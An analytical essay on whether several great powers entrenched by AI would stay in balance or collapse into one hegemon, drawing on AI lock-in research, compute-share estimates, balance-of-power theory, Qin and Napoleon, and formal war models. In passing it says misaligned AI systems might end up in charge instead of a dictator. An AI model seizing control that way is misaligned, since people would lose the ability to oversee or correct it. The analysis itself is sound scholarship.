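# Stability of a Multipolar World of AI-Entrenched Great Powers

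## What would a world of several AI-entrenched great powers look like?

A great power is a state strong enough that no other state can conquer it or dictate to it without unacceptable losses. Scholars of international politics also call such a state a pole. A unipolar world has one pole, a bipolar world has two, and a multipolar world has three or more. Europe before 1914 was multipolar, the Cold War was bipolar, and the world was unipolar for some years after 1991, when the United States had no equal. Writers on AI often use "multipolar" for any world with more than one pole.

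In all of these periods, people inside a great power could sometimes remove its rulers. Russians did so in 1917 and again in 1991, and Americans do it at elections. Rulers depend on soldiers, police and officials, and when enough of them refuse to serve, a government falls. Advanced AI could end that dependence by doing their work. An entrenched power is a state where this has happened, so that nobody inside it can remove or redirect the rulers. Much of the writing on this possibility imagines one such regime ruling the whole world. A world divided among several poses different problems, because each ruler, though safe from the people at home, still has to deal with the other rulers.

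A world of several AI-entrenched great powers raises two separate questions. The first is persistence, meaning whether the division among the powers continues. The second is the external check, meaning whether pressure from other states removes, reforms or restrains any ruler while the division continues. The answers can differ, since two powers might divide the world between them for a thousand years without ever putting pressure on each other's rulers.

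### How AI could entrench a ruler

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) examined in detail whether institutions built out of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue fixed goals for millions of years. AGI is AI able to do essentially all the work people can do, and lock-in is the point after which an important feature of the world is very unlikely ever to change. The paper concluded that such institutions would be technically feasible, but mostly left aside how likely anyone is to try to build them.

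The argument for AI entrenchment is that AI could both preserve an institution's goals and carry them out. A constitution or scripture records only a little of what its writers wanted, and later readers have to guess at the rest. An AI system that had learned a founder's wishes in depth could judge cases the founder never imagined, and error-correcting codes could keep that system intact in copies stored around the world. AI systems that shared the institution's goals would run its army, ministries and power stations. Because systems that go on learning might slowly change their values, the institution would often reset them to a tested state, refer hard decisions to fresh copies of the original, and follow the majority when copies disagreed.

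An AI-entrenched power could also afford to watch every citizen. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022, renting enough computing power to match or exceed a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, one around-the-clock AI guard per citizen would have cost about $88,000 a year. They estimate that the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Another decade at those rates would lower the annual cost per citizen to between $300 and $15,000, in a society that AGI would probably have made much richer.

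These capabilities are relevant to four things that have brought down governments, one of which is foreign intervention. Allied armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, and Spanish conquistadors with native allies destroyed an Aztec empire about a century old. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without invading it. Japan had almost entirely given up guns until an American fleet's visit in 1853 persuaded its government to rearm.

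Ageing and death are another cause, since a successor may have different ideas, whereas an AI system need never die or hand over power. A third is technological and social change. For example, farming favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. The last cause is internal rebellion, which can succeed either because the army and police join the rebels or stand aside, or because the rebels defeat a loyal army and police. Automating the army and police with loyal AI rules out the first route, and a large enough gap in strength between regime and population rules out the second.

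### What changes when several entrenched powers coexist

Rebellions and succession struggles are domestic matters, so AI would suppress them about as well in a world of four great powers as in a world of one, unless a rival power intervened by arming the rebels or sabotaging the AI systems.

Foreign intervention remains a possible source of instability in a world of several great powers. Finnveden and colleagues set it aside only for a highly unified world, and their argument needed only the claim that a world government would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted one.

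Technological change remains partly a threat to stability when there are several entrenched powers. They argued that an invention is unlikely to unseat a coalition already far ahead of everyone else. Among rough equals, however, an invention might well give one power a decisive advantage. Several of the safeguards they describe also work only for an institution without rivals. Such an institution can rely on slow, expensive AI systems that it understands thoroughly, because it can forbid anyone to build better ones. It can also halt research, or even philosophy, if new ideas threaten its values. An entrenched power with a competitor has to choose how much of this safety to give up in order to keep pace.

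The economist Bryan Caplan described an older form of the same dilemma in his essay on the totalitarian threat, which Econlib (2005) excerpted. A totalitarian state that coexists with freer ones must either expose its future leaders to outside influences that weaken their belief or fall dangerously behind. Caplan therefore saw movement towards world government as the great political danger. But this dilemma arises only if there are freer states to exert that influence, and a world in which every great power is entrenched might have no significant ones.

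Finnveden and colleagues limited their case for stability over millions of years to a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic superiority, or one that a large majority of the world's powers had agreed to set up and arm. For an institution without that position, they claimed only that it could pursue its goals faithfully until an outside force stopped it. They left open whether several such institutions would stop one another.

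They did not think lock-in strictly required a single ruler. They suggested that the world's values might stop changing by default if all the major technologies had been invented, people no longer aged, and anyone could easily give AI any goal without making it less effective. They also counted one kind of permanently divided world as a lock-in, in which independent groups spread into space in different directions and can never again coordinate.

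Asking how entrenched powers would treat one another assumes that entrenchment is achievable, which is disputed for good reasons. Finnveden and colleagues were less sure of the step that requires AI to adopt its owner's goals and keep them. If that step fails, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge rather than a dictator. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, put the chance of lasting totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%, by a calculation it called highly simplified. It gave a dictator who had the technology and tried to use it a 5% chance of success, and pointed out that new technology can help resistance movements too. That estimate is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, and it is unclear whether other entrenched powers would. A state would also not count as entrenched if its AI forces could crush any revolt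 but its people could still vote the government out.

### Three kinds of stability, five courses

Stability among great powers may mean that they fight no major war with one another, that none disappears, or that none changes its regime. These have not always occurred together. The Soviet Union broke up and its regime fell in 1991 without a great-power war. Europe's five great powers fought one another in the Seven Years' War, from 1756 to 1763, and all five survived. The Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union both before and after the Second World War, although the war killed more than twenty million Soviet citizens and ended Germany and Japan as great powers.

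Entrenchment, if it works, protects a regime from its own people, but it does not necessarily prevent war. A multipolar world could persist even if some powers did not survive, since a terrible war that reduced five great powers to three would still leave the world divided.

Events could take five courses from such a starting point. In one, the powers might go on competing, arming and allying against whichever of them looked likely to dominate, a practice known as balancing. This course gives an external check its best chance, but it also carries the most obvious risk of war.

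The great powers might instead settle into fixed spheres of influence, regions where one power has the final say and the others accept it. The best-known picture of this is in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in a passage reproduced in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6*. Three super-states fight continuously, though none can conquer another or would gain by doing so, and they "prop one another up, like three sheaves of corn". Their rulers need the war because a foreign enemy keeps their subjects obedient. In that picture, permanent rivalry restrains none of the rulers, so the existence of competitors is not enough to count as an external check.

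In a condominium, the great powers go further by controlling the world jointly and protecting each other's position, so a ruler in trouble can expect help from the others. AI might make this bargain easier to keep, because the powers could build AI systems together and give them the means to enforce it.

The two remaining courses end the division between the powers. In one, a single power achieves hegemony, or dominance of the whole system, either by conquest or by far outgrowing the rest. In the other, the powers merge by agreement. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), published in *Ethics & International Affairs*, reported that the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt had called a world government "inevitable". Neither course leaves an external check. 80,000 Hours observed that a global totalitarian government would be free of pressure from other states, which has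 been one of the main causes of such regimes' defeat.

### Who the poles are now

There are two AI great powers by computing power, the measure that matters most to AI developers. The United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing clusters by performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, which calls the AI world "currently bipolar". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that countries that used to lead in scientific supercomputing, such as Germany, Japan and France, had become marginal by then.

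More recent counts put China lower, though they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to trace chips, and estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counted by owner and put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

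Epoch AI estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (computing power measured in units of Nvidia's H100 chip) had been smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, or about a third of China's total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), a December 2026 article in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reported that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. So 5% is too low for the share of the world total that China can use, and roughly a tenth is a fair working number.

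Forecasts of China's share of AI computing power differ. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures computing power by the electricity it draws, projects that China's share will rise from about 11% now to 15% in 2031, with Europe at 5%. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Much depends on American export controls. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described them as standing between deal-making with China and strict enforcement, with a middle course more likely. The United States and China also both rely on others for hardware. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

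A country can be a pole without much computing power, however. Russia hardly figures in these counts, but it is still a great power by the definition above because its nuclear arsenal means that nobody can conquer it without unacceptable losses. Today's world has two poles by chips and at least three by the ability to resist conquest. The two numbers would match only if AI gave its owners a way to overcome nuclear weapons.

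American computing power is also mostly private property. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Segal contrasted about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024, and judged that the United States had not settled whether firms or the state should govern AI. He saw little doubt that the Communist Party was in command in China. It is therefore much harder to say who the entrenched rulers would be in America than in China.

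### Attempts to look ahead

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes eight scenarios that differ in how many actors develop AGI and whom it strengthens. The team drafted them after reviewing the literature, then tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers and revised them.

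| | Strengthens the United States | Strengthens its adversaries | Weakens both | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues chose their scenarios for impact rather than probability, and warned that their interviewees were mostly AI specialists who may have overrated technical factors. Even in the scenario most favourable to a multipolar world, the balance does not last. Laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all reach AGI and the military balance holds at first, but the United States and its allies then deny chips to their rivals and the gap between the two sides widens.

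The grid has no separate category for a world in which the United States and its adversaries gain proportionally at everyone else's expense. Pavel and colleagues mentioned this as a possible fifth outcome but included it in the first two columns because, they argued, such gains often tend to favour one side. That reason is disputable, and a lasting division among entrenched powers would most naturally develop from this outcome.

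Experts disagree even about the near future. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal surveyed members of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, and of a network of similar institutes abroad between 30 April and 16 June 2026. They received 362 responses, 237 of them complete. Respondents predicted how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, on a scale from two or three to dozens. About 46% expected concentration and 54% diffusion. Only 10% chose a score near the middle, so an average would represent few respondents' views.

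Brandt and Segal did not present their sample as representative, and it skews toward North Americans and older people. Of the respondents who described themselves, 84% lived in North America and 41% were sixty-five or older. Among those aged thirty-five to forty-nine, 61% expected concentration, as did 53% of those aged fifty to sixty-four, but only 32% of the oldest group did. About 57% of the two younger groups combined expected concentration, so the overall majority for diffusion comes from the oldest respondents. More respondents rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations (73%) than with technical developments in AI (39%).

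The scale also does not measure polarity, because an "actor" may be a company. Three American firms would count as a concentrated world, and so would one American firm and one Chinese firm. The answers on governance are more relevant to the five courses, because a condominium or a merger would need common rules. More than 80% of respondents rated the coherence of AI governance in 2035 below the midpoint of the scale. Asked what might change their forecasts, more than 65% thought that the open release of a major frontier model would spread capabilities, while 53% thought that a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate them. More surprisingly, 43% thought that a binding international treaty would also concentrate them. Brandt and Segal guessed that these respondents had Cold War arms control in mind and pictured a treaty that would limit how many actors could build frontier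 AI.

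## Do rival great powers reliably stop one of them from dominating?

The best-known argument that a divided world stays divided is balance-of-power theory. It holds that states live in anarchy, meaning no higher authority protects them from one another. When one state grows much stronger, the others cannot be sure how it will use its strength, so they prepare for the worst. Some build up their armies and industries, which Kenneth Waltz called internal balancing, and others form alliances, which he called external balancing. Weaker states also copy whatever made the leader strong. The leader therefore meets more resistance the further it pushes, and its bid for hegemony fails.

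Expansion also becomes harder as it proceeds, because armies lose strength with distance from home and a conqueror has to govern people who do not want it there. Some theorists give these difficulties more weight than alliances. Waltz thought balancing required only that no authority stood above the states and that the states wished to survive. A group of entrenched powers would meet both conditions, since neither depends on how a state is governed.

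### Two powers, three powers or many

Theorists disagree about how many great powers make for the most stable balance. Waltz (1964), in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, argued for two, because neither can leave the other for someone else to deal with. Each therefore responds quickly to what the other does, and each depends mainly on its own strength. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz noted that the balance between the superpowers hardly changed when China broke with the Soviet Union. Allies matter much more when there are several great powers. Germany in 1914 could not risk losing Austria-Hungary and followed it into war, whereas in the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that someone else would stop Hitler. Waltz (2000) later added that uncertainty about relative strength multiplies as the number of powers grows, and that it is hard to judge how well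 a coalition will hold together.

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, took the opposite side in the same year. They called a system stable if no state became dominant, most states survived and no large war broke out. Part of their case rests on the number of pairs among *n* powers, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which is one for two powers and ten for five. With more pairs, two states that quarrel over one matter are more likely to need each other's help, or a third state's, over another. Each power also has less attention for each rival, on average 1/(*n* − 1) of what it has for foreign powers, which is all of it in a world of two and a quarter of it in a world of five. Deutsch and Singer reasoned that a quarrel needs a certain amount of attention before it can grow into a war, so fewer quarrels would get that far. They thought even a multipolar system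 would destroy itself in the long run, though later than a bipolar one.

AI would weaken both arguments. Deutsch and Singer were thinking of a few overworked statesmen, but a government with AI planners could run as many analysts as its computing power allowed and watch every rival closely. The same planners might also reduce the miscalculation that worried Waltz. Both arguments are also more about war than about dominance. If one of two powers falters, nobody is left to hold back the other, whereas a world of five powers would still have four, though they would have to act together.

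The three-power case may be the relevant one, because today's world has at least three poles if a pole is a state that can resist conquest. In 1986 the political scientist Harrison Wagner argued that three roughly equal powers, A, B and C, would be safe. If A tried to absorb B, C would have to rescue B, because C could never restore the balance afterwards. But if two of the three combine, the third has no one left to turn to, so any friendship between the other two threatens its survival.

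Another political scientist, Randall Schweller, used numerical examples to work out which powers should side with each other. Suppose A has 9 units of strength, B has 6 and C has 3, and the winners of a war divide the loser's strength in proportion to their own.

| Winning pair | A afterwards | B afterwards | C afterwards | Largest share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B defeat C | 10.8 | 7.2 | 0 | 60% |
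| A and C defeat B | 13.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 75% |
| B and C defeat A | 0 | 12 | 6 | 67% |

C does better allied with B than with A, because it ends up with more strength and faces a rival twice its size rather than three times. The two weaker powers therefore usually have reason to unite against the strongest. But in every row, one survivor holds at least 60% of the total, and no third power remains to restrain it. B and C would do best to contain A without destroying it, which means stopping while they are winning.

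Rival powers failed to prevent domination in two ancient examples. In third-century China, the kingdoms of Shu and Wu were allied against the stronger Wei for much of the period. Wei nevertheless conquered Shu in 263, and the dynasty that replaced Wei's conquered Wu in 280. In the eastern Mediterranean, Egypt, Macedon and the Seleucid empire, which had all grown out of Alexander the Great's empire, coexisted for most of the third century BC. When Egypt weakened, the kings of the other two reportedly agreed to divide its possessions. Rome then intervened, and within two centuries it had absorbed all three.

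### The record outside Europe

Balance-of-power theory grew out of the history of modern Europe, where no state ever conquered the rest, so European history cannot show whether the theory holds generally. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007) examined eight cases from other places and earlier times, covering more than 2,000 years. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not support a general tendency for states to balance against a rising hegemon.

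In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) collected studies of Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They examined whether power stayed divided and whether states balanced against a threatening hegemon. Case after case ended in hegemony. They also checked whether states had tried to balance but been too weak, and found many reasons why states had not tried or had tried late.

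Their standard for hegemony is fairly loose. They count a system as mainly hierarchical if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. That includes outright conquest, but also Ming China's loose overlordship of Vietnam and of Korea, which still had its own king. So the finding does not show that great powers usually disappear, but it is evidence against the assumption that a would-be hegemon will reliably meet a coalition strong enough to stop it. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a blog post whose author also wrote a review essay on four books about the subject, similarly concluded that strong versions of the theory could not survive the evidence, and that a weak version could survive only by giving up Waltz's predictions about how the system as a whole turns out.

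Kaufman and colleagues also suggested why Europe may have been unusual. New powers kept joining from its edges, above all Russia and later the United States, and they helped to defeat whichever state was strongest at the centre. The present system already covers the whole world, so no new power can join from outside. One could still rise from among the weaker states, but powers already far ahead would be watching.

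### How Qin conquered its rivals

Qin's conquest of China is the clearest failure of balancing, partly because balancing had worked there for about three centuries. Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) compares ancient China with Europe between 1495 and 1815. From 656 BC, rival states in China checked one ambitious power after another. Coalitions stopped Chu twice in the seventh century BC, and defeats by Qi ended Wei's bid for supremacy in the 340s BC.

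Qin was one of the weaker great powers until 356 BC, when it began a series of reforms. Its rulers removed the nobility from government and built a hierarchy of officials that reached down to individual households. They gave land to every registered man, taxed nearly everything above subsistence and conscripted the whole male population. Soldiers won land and honours for victory and faced torture or death for desertion. Other states had tried most of these measures, but none had applied them so thoroughly. By Hui's count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers in the three centuries before the reforms, and 51 of the 95 in the 135 years after them.

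Alliances responded to only eight of those 51 wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three beat Qin without doing lasting damage. The idea of a grand coalition was familiar from the 330s onwards, but the six other great powers kept fighting over territory. The strategist Zhang Yi told Qin's king that "even blood brothers fight over money", and the six attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars.

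Qin also worked to keep its rivals apart. In 312 BC it faced an alliance of Qi and Chu, the two strongest states. Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon Qi, but handed over only six after Chu did so. Chu attacked in anger, lost badly and gave up 600 *li* of its own. In 247 BC an alliance under a general from Wei drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials at Wei's court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and no effective coalition formed again.

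The other states were also slow to recognize Qin as the main danger. Qi looked more threatening than Qin for half a century, and an alliance crushed Qi in 284 BC. Qin was plainly the strongest only after that, and by then most of its rivals were too weak to recover, partly because Qin killed captured and defeated soldiers in large numbers. Qin held about half the territory in the system by 257 BC. It conquered the six remaining states one at a time between 230 and 221 BC, turning them into prefectures.

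The Qin dynasty fell to rebellion in 206 BC, 15 years after its last conquest. Hui attributes the revolt to crushing taxes and forced labour. AI-run police and armies might prevent such a revolt, so a Qin entrenched by AI might have lasted much longer.

### Why Louis XIV and Napoleon failed

Louis XIV of France faced coalitions that included England, the Dutch Republic and the Austrian Habsburgs from 1688 to 1697 and again from 1701 to 1714. His grandson kept the Spanish throne, but the peace barred any union of the French and Spanish crowns, and France was left deep in debt. Hui's comparison suggests that the coalitions only partly explain why France failed to dominate Europe. French kings had long raised money by selling public offices and signing future taxes over to lenders. She calls such methods self-weakening expedients because they paid for current campaigns by reducing what the state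 could raise later. The coalitions also did not weaken Louis's hold on power in France, and he was still king when he died in 1715.

Revolutionary France swept away much of that system and adopted conscription, direct rule and promotion by merit, and by 1810 Napoleon was close to dominating the continent. Hui gives several reasons why he failed. The French reforms were so novel that they alarmed all the other states at once, whereas Qin's had looked like a weak state catching up. Napoleon also relied on allies, who supplied half of the roughly 600,000 men he took into Russia in 1812. Qin had raised as many from its own population to invade Chu, although France, with about 25 million people, was probably more populous than all the Warring States together. Because Napoleon needed defeated states as allies, he could not destroy them as Qin had, and Prussia and Austria rebuilt their armies and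 turned on him. Britain, whose public credit was much better than France's, paid for much of the resistance.

Some critics of balance-of-power theory think that Napoleon was defeated by his own overexpansion rather than by balancing. Hui replies that anyone seeking to rule a whole system must eventually attack neutrals and allies, and that what matters is how well he plans those attacks. She also rejects the idea that geography explains the different outcomes in China and Europe, since Qin had mountains and great rivers to cross too. Two cases cannot settle how much each cause mattered, but they show that a long record of successful balancing is weak evidence that the next bid for dominance will fail, especially if the bidder has found a better way to mobilise its society.

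### What entrenchment and AI planners would change

The simplest way balancing fails is through free-riding. Every state gains if another stops the leader, so each is tempted to leave the work to others, and distant states are more tempted than neighbours. AI planners would not remove that temptation, and very good ones might recommend free-riding more often because they could work out exactly how long their rulers could wait. Entrenchment could make resistance easier, since rulers with automated armies would not need to persuade taxpayers or fear casualties. Such rulers would probably free-ride somewhat less than past governments. The number of powers matters more, though, because in a world of two there is nobody to free-ride on.

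Some states join the stronger side, which theorists call bandwagoning, in the hope of sharing the gains or escaping attack. Entrenchment seems more likely to weaken resistance here than to strengthen it. Qin bribed officials in rival states and had good generals dismissed. AI officials could not be bribed with gold, but if thousands of them were copies of one system, a rival who learned to subvert one might subvert them all. The ruler could still be tempted by a promise of safe rule over a smaller domain, and an entrenched ruler, unlike an ordinary one, would not risk a coup or a revolt by trading away independence. The main protection is that such promises are hard to believe, because the stronger side would be even stronger once it had won.

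States also misjudge who threatens them. AI planners could compare armies and economies far better than the court of Chu could, but only with reliable data. Epoch AI's high estimate of chip smuggling into China is more than five times its low one, and better algorithms are easier to hide than chips. Entrenched states would also be harder to spy on if loyal AI systems replaced the officials who now defect or leak. On balance, states might misjudge visible forces less often and the most important AI capabilities more often.

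AI would probably favour domination most by helping a conqueror turn gains into further power. Past empires often spent more on holding a province than they got from it, and local loyalties made this worse. Spanish guerrillas tied down Napoleon's troops, and nationalism helped to end the European colonial empires. A power with automated police could hold territory without its inhabitants' consent, and one with automated industry would need the land, energy and minerals more than the people's labour. A defender can still limit the conqueror's gains, for example by wrecking a chip factory before losing it. But if conquerors reliably gained more than they spent, each success would make the next easier, as happened with Qin's conquests after 284 BC.

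Entrenchment could also make it easier for other powers to catch up with the leading one. Kaufman and colleagues noted that states often fail to copy a successful rival because powerful groups at home would lose from the reforms. An entrenched ruler could overrule those groups. But keeping pace by copying a rival's AI can mean replacing systems the ruler already trusts, so the rulers with the firmest grip at home may be slow to adopt the AI they need to resist a dominant rival.

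### Do nuclear weapons make the old cases irrelevant?

Qin could conquer its neighbours because none of them could destroy it in return. A state that tried to conquer a nuclear power today would risk losing its cities, so it is reasonable to doubt that we can learn much about the United States, China and Russia from the Warring States. The objection is strong for outright conquest, as long as the arsenals would survive a first strike. Waltz nevertheless held that large changes in weaponry and in the number of great powers had not transformed international politics, and that the past could still serve as a guide.

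Nuclear weapons protect the state that has them, but they do not guarantee its share of the world's power. Only nine states have them, and a leading power could bring the rest under its control, or tie their industries and resources to its own, without attacking its nuclear rivals. This resembles Qin's early strategy of taking nearby territories, none of them worth a general war to any other state, and using them as bases for the next advance. If a leading power expanded this way, no single step would give its rivals a clear reason to threaten nuclear war.

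Nuclear arsenals may weaken the motive to balance against a stronger state, because a ruler who feels safe behind such weapons has less reason to stop other states from growing. After 1991 the United States was far stronger than any other state, but Russia and China, both nuclear-armed, formed no military alliance against it. They may have judged that it did not mean to conquer them, and it did not try. But their arsenals also gave them some safety even though they had not reduced its lead.

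## When do models of conflict end in a single hegemon?

Formal models simplify history, but they make it easier to see what a lasting balance requires. In the chapter *System stability and the balance of power*, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989) worked out these requirements for any number of states. Their book distinguishes system stability, in which no state risks losing its sovereignty, from resource stability, in which power shifts between states only because some economies do better than others. They concluded that both kinds are possible.

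In this theory, a coalition wins if it holds more than half of all resources, and a winning coalition is minimal if losing any member would end its majority. A state survives if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition, because other states then have a reason to save it.

Suppose four powers hold 40, 35, 20 and 5 per cent of the world's resources. Any two of the three largest have a majority (75, 60 or 55 per cent). The power with 20 per cent is therefore as useful a partner as the one with 40, and it is safe. The power with 5 per cent never turns a losing coalition into a winning one, so the other three can divide its resources among themselves.

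Growth by the largest power can save the smallest one. If the shares were 48, 27, 20 and 5 per cent, the second and third powers would hold only 47 per cent between them and would need the fourth to stop the first. At exactly 50 per cent, the others cannot beat the largest power, but it cannot expand either. None of them will help it, because the helper would then face a power with more than half the total. Above 50 per cent, it can defeat the others without help, so none of them is safe.

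The theory assumes that the larger side always wins and that states think several moves ahead. Qin's rivals often did not think that far ahead, though AI planners might. The theory also measures power by resources alone, so if computing power were the measure, it would wrongly treat Russia as the dispensable fourth power despite its nuclear weapons.

### Adding luck to war

When the outcomes of wars are uncertain, repeated fighting tends to reduce the number of powers. If two equal powers have five provinces each, and a fair coin decides who takes one province in each war, it takes 25 wars on average for one of them to own all ten. It would usually take fewer if the larger side were more likely to win each war.

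Political scientists have simulated more elaborate versions of this contest. In 1977 Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka modelled a map of small hexagonal states that could attack their neighbours, seek allies and annex what they won. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll developed the design in a 1990 book, giving states different rules about when to fight and whom to help. Many of these simulations ended in a universal empire, but the rules affected how long several states survived. Lars-Erik Cederman's simulations in the 1990s mixed states that sought conquest with states that only defended themselves, and the number of great powers at the end varied. These results all depend on rules the designers chose, so they are better evidence that hegemony can arise unplanned than of how often it would.

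In *The Strategy of Conquest*, Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2017) asked which rules matter most. In their model, each ruler can attack neighbouring kingdoms, and the winner of a war takes everything the loser had. One common formula for the chance that A beats B is *a*^γ / (*a*^γ + *b*^γ), where *a* and *b* are their resources and γ measures how much an advantage in resources counts. The table applies this formula to a war between a ruler with 60 units of resources and a ruler with 40.

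| γ | Chance that the richer ruler wins | Richer ruler's expected resources | Poorer ruler's expected resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 55 | 45 |
| 1 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 69% | 69 | 31 |

War therefore favours the richer ruler when γ is above 1 and the poorer one when it is below 1. When war favours the richer ruler and there are at least three kingdoms, Dziubiński and colleagues proved that every ruler, even the poorest, attacks as soon as possible. The strongest ruler wants to fight the others one by one before they absorb each other. The others can foresee this, and if they waited they would only face a larger enemy. The fighting stops when one ruler has conquered every reachable kingdom. In the version published in 2021, they described an uncertain, gradual start followed by rapid expansion, which they found consistent with the rise of the first Chinese empire, the Qin.

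Peace is possible when war favours the poorer side. A poor ruler would rather let others fight and then attack the enlarged winner, and everyone may hold back if a single war would set off all the rest. Peace can last only if no ruler is very rich, because all the others will fight for a very rich kingdom.

The destruction that war causes also limits conquest. Suppose γ is 2 and a war destroys a tenth of what the two sides own. A ruler with 60 units who attacks one with 40 can expect to end up with about 62, and so still gains by attacking. A ruler with 90 who attacks one with 10 can expect about 89, and so does better to leave the neighbour alone. Dziubiński and colleagues pointed out that poor kingdoms could survive in this way as buffers between large ones. If a war destroyed half of everything, the richer ruler could never gain, because even certain victory would leave 50 units, less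 than that ruler had at the start.

Nuclear deterrence resembles this last case. AI could undermine it by helping an attacker disable the other side's arsenal, which would make victory much less destructive. AI could also raise γ if a modest lead in computing power or algorithms were enough to decide a war. Neither effect is certain, but both would push towards hegemony.

### Who starts the wars

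Rulers go to war out of miscalculation, honour and ambition, not only because they are likely to win. *Conflict Initiation Function Shapes the Evolution of Persistent Outcomes in Group Conflict* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Marcos-Prieto, 2024) therefore treats a group's chance of starting a war separately from its chance of winning. It assumes that wars are rare and that any attacker, however weak, has some chance of gaining something.

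In one model of conflict, the long-run outcome depends on who tends to attack. The world spends nearly all its time under a hegemon if stronger groups are more likely to start wars against weaker ones, and in an even balance if weaker groups are more likely to attack stronger ones. If strength doesn't affect who attacks, every division of resources can recur. The odds of victory affect only how quickly the world reaches its long-run outcome.

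This seems to contradict Dziubiński and colleagues, who treat the odds of victory as central, but the disagreement is mostly about rulers' motives. The rulers in their model weigh their chances, so the odds determine who attacks. AI planners would presumably make real rulers more calculating, and the odds would then matter more. The models that predict a balance assume that even the weakest group can win something back, which is harder to defend for entrenched powers.

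### Outsiders, soldiers and merchants

The economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica have argued that conflict normally ends in hegemony unless outsiders prevent it. An outsider can interfere in a region but is hard to conquer, because mountains, sea or superior force protect it. England was an outsider to continental Europe for centuries. When Napoleon marched on Moscow in 1812, Wellington took the opportunity to advance in French-dominated Spain.

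*Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2013) compares regions by this standard. A single state ruled China for about 72% of the time from 221 BC to the present, Egypt for 87% of the period from 2686 to 1069 BC, and Persia for 84% of the period from 550 BC to AD 651. India and post-Roman Europe were the main exceptions. Central Asia had about 5% of India's population and England about 8% of continental Europe's, while Mongolia had less than half a per cent of China's. *State Power and Conflict Driven Evolution* (Levine and Modica, 2021) pools India, China and Europe and estimates that hegemony prevailed for about 37% of the roughly two millennia before the industrial revolution.

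*Survival of the Weakest* (Levine and Modica, 2022) added a theory of why wars begin. Two societies each start with one unit of land. Each has a commercial elite that pays a military elite. The payment is 1 in an extractive society, where the military elite is in charge, and a smaller amount, τ, in an inclusive society, where the commercial elite is in charge. If one society conquers the other, its military elite receives a payment of 1 from the conquered commercial elite.

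In each period, one group has the chance to attack its neighbour or, if its society is occupied, to revolt. A random shock represents everything else that makes war more or less attractive, and it usually makes war very unattractive. If the group does attack, its chance of success is

base chance + α × (*x*ₐ − [(1 − φ)*x*_d + φ]).

Here *x*ₐ and *x*_d are the efforts of attacker and defender, from 0 to 1, and α measures how much effort matters. The strength of outsiders, η, sets the base chance of success. Stronger outsiders lower this chance for an attacker in a balance of power and raise it for a rebel against a hegemon. The strength of fortifications is φ. Defense depends only on fortifications when φ is 1 and only on the defender's effort when φ is 0.

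Levine and Modica then looked for the stochastically stable state, the one the system occupies almost all the time when wars are very rare. The expected wait before a change is roughly *e*^(σ*r*), where σ measures how rare the impulse to fight is and *r* measures how little the deciding group stands to gain. In a simplified world that alternates between balance (*r* = 0.7) and hegemony (*r* = 0.5), if σ is 10, a balance lasts about 1,100 periods on average and a hegemony about 150, so the world is in balance 88% of the time. If σ is 30, it is in balance more than 99% of the time. Both arrangements still break down, but the share of time spent in the less durable one approaches zero as σ rises.

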